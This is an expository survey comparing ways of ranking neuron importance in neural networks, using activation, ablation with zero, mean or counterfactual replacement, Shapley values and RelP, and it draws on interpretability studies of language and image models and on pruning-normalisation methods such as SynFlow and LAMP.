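*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), a study of neurons in translation and language models, describes the usual procedure. The researchers rank the neurons, set a growing percentage of them to zero starting from the top of the list, and record how far performance falls. Then they repeat this from the bottom. If the ranking is good, performance falls much faster when the top neurons are removed first. They also try keeping only the top or bottom neurons and setting the rest to zero.

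Removing neurons at random shows how much damage an uninformative ranking would do. In the four-neuron example, activation ranks h1 first, and removing h1 leaves the probability of A at 99.75%. Removing one neuron at random leaves it at 87% on average, because one of the four is h2, and removing h2 makes the classes tie. Ranking by activation therefore does worse than chance here, though the example was built to make h1 useless.

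At p = 0.5, the neurons flagged by influence hold about half of their layer's activation by definition. Setting them to zero would probably disturb the next layer more than zeroing the same number of random neurons, simply because it removes more activation. A fairer test would also remove random sets with the same total activation, and sets chosen by activation times weight. These tests would take little computing, since the 2024 classifier apparently has only 256 hidden neurons.

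### What to put in a neuron's place

Instead of setting a neuron to zero, an analyst can replace its value with its mean over many inputs, or with its value on a counterfactual, a different input chosen for comparison. In the example, the input (2, 1, 1) gives A a lead of 6 over B, while (0, 1, 2) makes the network predict B. The table shows A's lead for the first input after replacing one neuron's value. The mean is over these two inputs.

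| Neuron replaced | By zero | By the mean | By its value for (0, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| h2 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| h3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| h4 | 6 | 1 | −4 |

When activations are replaced with zeros, only h2 matters. When they are replaced with their counterfactual values instead, replacing h4 reverses the prediction, while replacing h2 increases A's lead. Both results are correct, because A needs h2 to fire to win, but h4 explains why the network predicts A for one input and B for the other.

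Zero would be an odd choice for the 2024 classifier because its hidden neurons use a sigmoid, which never outputs zero. A zeroed neuron would therefore send the output layer a value that never occurred in training. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) found that whether zero or the mean does less damage in dense networks depends on the activation function, the regularisation (penalties on large weights during training) and the order of removal.

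In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama tested how the choice of replacement value affects accuracy in three language models and an image classifier, ViT. They replaced the values of a randomly chosen half of the neurons in the attention layers, using several methods, including their own, which uses each neuron's most common value. The figures are the percentage of top predictions that were correct.

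| Model | Intact | Most common value | Mean | Zero | Values from random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 55 | 45 | 42 | 42 | 26–30 |
| Mistral 7B | 60 | 51 | 50 | 48 | 18–27 |
| RoBERTa Large | 73 | 53 | 51 | 49 | 16–25 |
| ViT Base | 80 | 48 | 49 | 49 | 39 |

The first three replacements give similar results, probably because most of these neurons have activations centred near zero. Values from random inputs do far more damage. Pochinkov and colleagues suggest that ablation hurts a model both by removing information and by pushing later layers into states that do not normally occur. Replacing half of Mistral's neurons lowered performance by 9 to 42 points, depending on the replacement. A large drop is therefore weak evidence that the removed neurons were important, unless removing random neurons in the same way does less harm.

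### When one neuron covers for another

Suppose two neurons each have an activation of 1, and the output is their sum capped at 1. Removing either neuron changes nothing, but removing both reduces the output to 0. An analyst who ablates one neuron at a time would conclude that neither matters. Activation would be the better measure in this case, since both neurons fire strongly.

Larger networks have a lot of this redundancy, which makes weak results hard to interpret. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed the ten GoogLeNet filters that ranked highest by averaged gradient, and the prediction changed for only 5 of 100 images. The ranking may have picked the wrong filters, or the network may have had others that could serve the same function.

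Removing neurons cumulatively can reveal pairs like the one above, provided both neurons are near the top of the list. Shapley values can reveal such pairs wherever the neurons rank, because they average over combinations of neurons.

### Weight size in small networks

Dixit and colleagues used Shapley values to rank the 200 hidden neurons of a dense network that classifies handwritten digits. They trained it ten times each with no regularisation, with an L1 penalty (on the sum of the absolute weights) and with an L2 penalty (on the sum of the squared weights). Removing the top 40 neurons reduced accuracy to chance in the regularised networks, but only to 50% in the unregularised ones. Removing the other 160 had no effect on the regularised networks and slightly reduced accuracy in the unregularised ones.

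A good ranking should produce this pattern, although Shapley values have an advantage in such a test because they are averages of removal effects. The difference between the networks is more informative, because the same test on the same task gives a much weaker result when the network spreads its computation over more neurons. Dixit and colleagues also found neurons in the unregularised networks that helped with some digits and hurt with others, which a single score for overall accuracy would hide.

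Shapley values and weight size were almost uncorrelated in unregularised networks with just enough neurons for the task. The correlation rose as Dixit and colleagues added neurons. Under regularisation, especially with the L1 penalty, it was high at every network size. One explanation they offer is that a network with barely enough neurons uses all of them, so weight size is a poor guide to which neurons matter most. Penalties push unneeded weights towards zero, so the large weights that remain are a better guide.

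An analyst therefore can't assume that a shortcut validated on one network will work on another, even one with the same architecture. The same caution would apply to activation size, which this experiment did not test.

Even the weights leading directly to the output can be misleading. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained a small transformer, the architecture behind most language models, to classify elliptic curves as rank 0 or rank 1. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, which has finitely many solutions in fractions if the curve's rank is 0 and infinitely many if it is 1. The model classifies about 99% of curves correctly.

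Konda ranked the 512 neurons in the last dense block by the size of each neuron's weight on the difference between the two logits. A second ranking used the gap between a neuron's average activations for the two kinds of curve, relative to the spread of its activations. The ten neurons with the largest weights all fell outside the top 100 of the second ranking.

The five largest-weight neurons, combined using the model's own weights, did not distinguish between the two kinds of curve. They scored 0.501 to 0.507 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A separately trained linear classifier scored 0.992 using only the top 20 neurons of the second ranking.

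A neuron with a large weight and nearly the same activation for every curve works like a bias. It may add a lot to a logit without helping to separate the classes. Setting it to zero could seriously harm the model's performance, while replacing its activation with the mean would change almost nothing. Konda did not ablate the ten neurons, so the disagreement between weight and class information does not show which of them the model needs.

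The same study includes a closer parallel to normalised activation. Attention weights, which determine how much a transformer draws on each part of its input, are also shares that add up to 1. In one attention head, a large share was a poor guide to a large effect. The input for the prime number 11 received 10% of the attention, the most among the primes Konda lists, but copying the model's internal activations at that position from one curve to another had an effect of less than 0.01, where 1 would mean a complete switch to the other curve's output. The input for the prime 31 received less than 1% of the attention and had the largest effect, 0.034. The two measures aren't perfectly matched, because the copying changed all the model's activations at that position, not just the information this head used.

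### Image classifiers

Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, made one of the earlier comparisons between activation and ablation. Their networks had three convolutional layers and two dense layers of 512 neurons, and classified digits, Japanese characters or items of clothing. The team mapped each network's neurons, placing those that respond similarly close together, and coloured the map in three ways: by activation, by selectivity for one class, and by how specifically removing the neuron affected the accuracy for one class. For the activation map, they rescaled each layer's values to run from 0 to 1 because raw values differed so much between layers. Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues later normalised activations for much the same reason.

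The three colourings highlighted different groups of neurons. Meyes and colleagues concluded that activation strength, selectivity and ablation effect are each not enough to establish a neuron's importance. They include ablation because removing one neuron can't show whether that neuron is important in itself or only belongs to an important path.

The evidence is suggestive but not precise. "Influence and impact" compares the maps by eye, and its activation picture shows the response to a single image, while its ablation picture uses every test image of the class. Some of the mismatch may come from that difference. The paper also cites Morcos and colleagues, who found that highly selective neurons are not necessarily more important than unselective ones. That result is relevant to the specialisation score, which also measures how strongly a neuron favours a class, not how the network uses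 that neuron.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* compares activations with contributions more systematically, using ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For 50,000 images, the researchers used integrated gradients to calculate how much each channel contributed to the winning logit. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these contributions to find modes, which are groups of channels that tend to contribute together. The autoencoder describes each image with only a few active modes. For comparison, the researchers repeated the procedure on the activations.

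For each class, the experiment removed the channels with the largest weights in the mode that best matched the class. Accuracy on another class, chosen at random, served as a control. When the modes were based on contributions, fewer channels had to be removed to destroy the network's ability to recognise the class. For "black widow", removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and had little effect on the others. Keeping only the selected channels left a network that could recognise black widows and not much else.

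The advantage depended on depth, and removal became much more effective between the network's sixth and seventh blocks. In every layer the study examined, contributions were also concentrated in fewer channels than activations, so many channels that fire for an image appear to contribute little to its classification.

In the deeper half of ViT-B, a vision transformer, removing the units in the activation modes for a class hurt other classes more than the class itself. The researchers suggest that some units that respond strongly to a class work against it. If so, an analyst who highlighted those units as support for the class would be wrong about the direction of their effect as well as its size. Choosing units by their contributions became more effective in the same layers, although removal worked less well overall than in ResNet-50.

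This is good evidence that contributions are better than activations for choosing what to remove. It does not directly test the influence score, which is used to select neurons for one image, because the researchers selected groups of channels for a whole class and passed both measures through an autoencoder. The difference between contributions and activations might be smaller in a final dense block, where fewer layers separate a neuron from the output, but nobody seems to have measured it.

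### About 200 neurons in a language model

Arora and colleagues tested the neuron scores from RelP, which multiplies activation by a coefficient from relevance propagation. Their main task was subject–verb agreement. For example, a model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They used four types of sentence and the language model Llama 3.1 8B. For each type, they chose neurons using 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences and tested the selection on 40 new pairs.

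The measure m is the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the incorrect one. Arora and colleagues kept the selected neurons, replaced all the others with their means, and calculated

faithfulness = (m with only the selected neurons − m with none) / (m of the full model − m with none)

They also removed the selected neurons and kept the rest. The same fraction, with the rest in place of the selection, is their completeness. An ideal selection has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so it can do the task alone and the model cannot do the task without it. (Ameisen and colleagues use the word "completeness" for something else.)

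In the four-neuron example, with zeros as replacements, h2 alone is the ideal selection for A's lead. Keeping only h2 preserves the full lead of 6, and removing it reduces the lead to 0. The influence score at p = 0.5 selects h1, whose faithfulness of 0 and completeness of 1 are the reverse of the ideal.

The 200 or so neurons gave nearly perfect values on both measures, averaged over the four types of sentence. The model has roughly 459,000 neurons in its dense blocks, and Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately for each word it acts on, so the selected fraction is even smaller than about 200 in 459,000. However, the test leaves the model's attention layers running, and the 200 neurons could not produce the right verb without them.

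Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many units when they selected from the outputs of the dense blocks, after the model has mixed the neurons together, as when they selected neurons. They saw the same general pattern when they replaced neurons with zero instead of the mean.

Their baselines did not include a ranking by activation alone, so the experiment does not show how far behind RelP such a ranking would be. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) makes a closer comparison. It looks for the earlier components that drive a given neuron in a language model's dense blocks. Ranking them by how much their activations vary did markedly worse than a score that also uses the weights. In three sizes of GPT-2, the weights alone did nearly as well as the full score. Weights could be a poor guide in small networks, but here they were specific to the neuron under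 study, and an average over all of a neuron's weights loses that information.

RelP still needed human judgement. When Arora and colleagues traced how Llama finds the capital of the state containing Dallas, they excluded 12 neurons by hand because they appeared in every dataset and at many word positions. Hohman and colleagues had done the same with Summit's always-active channels. Without a second prompt for comparison, RelP measures each neuron against zero, so a neuron that always makes the same contribution can score highly. It would score near zero if it were measured against its mean instead.

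Some of the remaining neurons had large effects. One responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Changing its activation alone switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 such questions.

### Ranking whole blocks

RelP's advantage was smaller for larger units, such as attention heads and whole dense blocks. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests how well a method finds the units of these kinds that a model needs for a task. One of its measures averages the distance between faithfulness and 1 over selections of different sizes, so lower is better. On Llama 3.1, RelP and attribution patching, the simpler gradient method it modifies, both scored 0.08, while random selection scored 0.74.

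*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains the scores instead of deriving them from a formula. At each training step, the method picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring components and replaces the others with values from a counterfactual prompt. It then adjusts the scores to preserve the model's answer despite the replacement. Because k keeps changing, the method learns a single ranking that works for small and large selections.

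The method leads the benchmark's public ranking with an average of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. This score is an average of faithfulness, which has no upper limit. A value above 1 means the selected components favour the correct answer more strongly than the full model does, for instance because the selection leaves out components that oppose it. Such a selection is useful for controlling a model but less useful for explaining it, because the opposing components are part of how the model reached its answer. The same researchers introduced a second measure, based on whether the selection still favours the correct answer, partly to avoid this problem.

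A ranking trained on removal effects is less surprising when it does well on a removal test, as with Shapley values. But it is a useful upper benchmark for scores that take less compute. If a formula based on activations came close to the trained ranking on a dense classifier, an analyst would have good reason to use the formula.

### Rankings that agree only at the top

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied subject–verb agreement in the language model Pythia-1b. They used RelP to find candidate neurons, then tested them by intervening on them. Their final circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head. Replacing their values with their means removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb. Copying their values from a sentence with the opposite number, such as one with "keys" instead of "key", moved the preference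 83% of the way to the other verb.

All the neurons in the relevant layers and positions, together with the same head, achieved 83% and 88%. The circuit uses about one six-thousandth as many neurons. Yao and colleagues added a few neurons found by another method and removed three that proved redundant, so the selection was not purely automatic.

They also checked how much the ranking depended on details of the score by comparing two versions of RelP. One counts only effects that reach the output without passing through other dense blocks, and the other counts all effects. The two versions shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024, though chance alone would give fewer than ten. All 18 neurons in the circuit were in the top 35 of both rankings.

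The two longer lists worked almost equally well, although about two-thirds of their neurons differed. Together with the relevant attention heads, the first list recovered 98% of the preference when removed and 99% when copied, and the second recovered 95% on both tests. The top 16 neurons alone accounted for only about half to two-thirds of the gain from adding neurons, so the lower-ranked neurons also contributed. Apparently, several different sets of lower-ranked neurons can make this contribution.

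*NeuCEPT* (2022) found much the same in image classifiers. It added noise to every neuron except those a method had selected, then measured how well the network still worked. Different methods selected different neurons but could get similar average results. Passing a removal test therefore shows that a selection is good enough, but other selections may be just as good.

This means the first few neurons highlighted in a picture are more reliable than the rest. The 2024 influence score gives every flagged neuron the same value, so the picture doesn't show which neurons come first. Normalised activation would at least preserve the order.

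The number of neurons that matter can also change while a network's behaviour stays almost the same. Yao and colleagues counted how many neurons at the subject of the sentence they needed to control at least half of Pythia-1b's preference. The count fell unevenly from about 555 early in training to 31 at the end, while accuracy went from 99% to 95%. A fixed threshold such as p = 0.5 would follow this change only if the activations became more concentrated at the same rate, which the definition doesn't ensure.

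### What pruning says about dividing by a layer's total

An engineer pruning a network's weights, neurons or channels has to decide how much to remove from each layer, which requires scores that are comparable across layers. Researchers have therefore tested per-layer normalisation more directly in pruning than in interpretability.

Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2017), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, scored each channel by an estimate of how much its removal would change the network's error:

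score = |average of (activation × gradient of the error)|

They divided each raw score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores in its layer, because the scores differed in scale between layers. They concluded that this normalisation was important for ranking channels across the whole network. They also concluded that, even with normalisation, the gradient-based score was much better than the alternatives, which included mean activation.

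Later work suggests that a better score may need less correction. In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) again estimated the effect on the error, but without needing a separate sensitivity analysis for each layer. This makes sense, because effects on the same error are in the same units in every layer. Their estimates had a correlation above 93% with a reliable measure of the true effect.

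Dividing by a layer's total can also cause a problem, which Tanaka, Kunin and colleagues (2020) analysed in *Pruning Neural Networks without Any Data by Iteratively Conserving Synaptic Flow*. They considered scores of the form

score of a weight = weight × gradient of the output with respect to that weight

In a ReLU network, the scores entering a hidden neuron have the same total as the scores leaving it. For the logit of A in the example, the weight from h2 to A scores 2·3 = 6. The two non-zero weights entering h2 and the bias of h2 each score 2, which also adds up to 6. If biases are ignored, every layer has the same total score, so a weight in a larger layer has a lower score on average.

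With its inferred widths, the 2024 classifier would have 512 × 256 = 131,072 weights entering the hidden layer and 256 × 2 = 512 entering the output layer. The average score in the first group would be 256 times lower. Removing the lowest-scoring weights across the whole network would therefore take mainly from the first group, and could remove all of it before the second group had lost many. Losing every weight in a layer, which Tanaka and colleagues call layer collapse, cuts the path from input to output, so the network can no longer be trained.

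Their solution is to prune in many small steps and recalculate the scores after each one. As a layer shrinks, the same total score is shared among fewer weights, so their scores rise and they are less likely to be pruned. Their algorithm, SynFlow, uses this method with a score that needs no data. They tested it with up to 99.99% of the weights removed.

Normalised activations also add up to the same total in every layer, so neurons in wider layers tend to have smaller shares. Removing the neurons with the lowest shares across a whole network would therefore tend to empty the widest layers first, whatever those layers do. Influence avoids this by applying its threshold to each layer separately.

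LAMP, short for layer-adaptive magnitude-based pruning, changes the denominator instead. Lee, Park and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Layer-Adaptive Sparsity for the Magnitude-Based Pruning*. They sort the weights in a layer from smallest to largest and calculate

LAMP score = w² / (w² + the squares of all larger weights in the layer)

For weights of 1, 2 and 3, the LAMP scores are 1/14, 4/13 and 1. Multiplying the whole layer by 10 leaves them unchanged. The largest weight in every layer always scores 1, so each layer keeps at least one weight until all the lower-scoring weights in the network have been removed. In tests on image classifiers, LAMP did better than other common ways of dividing the pruning between layers.

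LAMP keeps the order of weights within a layer, just as normalised activation keeps the order of neurons. Its success shows that a good normalisation can improve the balance between layers, but gives no reason to think the order within a layer is right. That order matters most to an analyst looking at a dense block with a single hidden layer. Rescaling one neuron can change the order without changing the network's output, as Asiaee's experiment showed for activation variance.

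Pruning also has a less demanding goal than explanation. Engineers usually retrain a network after removing parts of it, so the remaining neurons can take over lost functions. They judge the result by accuracy over a whole dataset. A neuron may be safe to remove by that standard and still decide the prediction for a particular input, as h4 does for (0, 1, 2).
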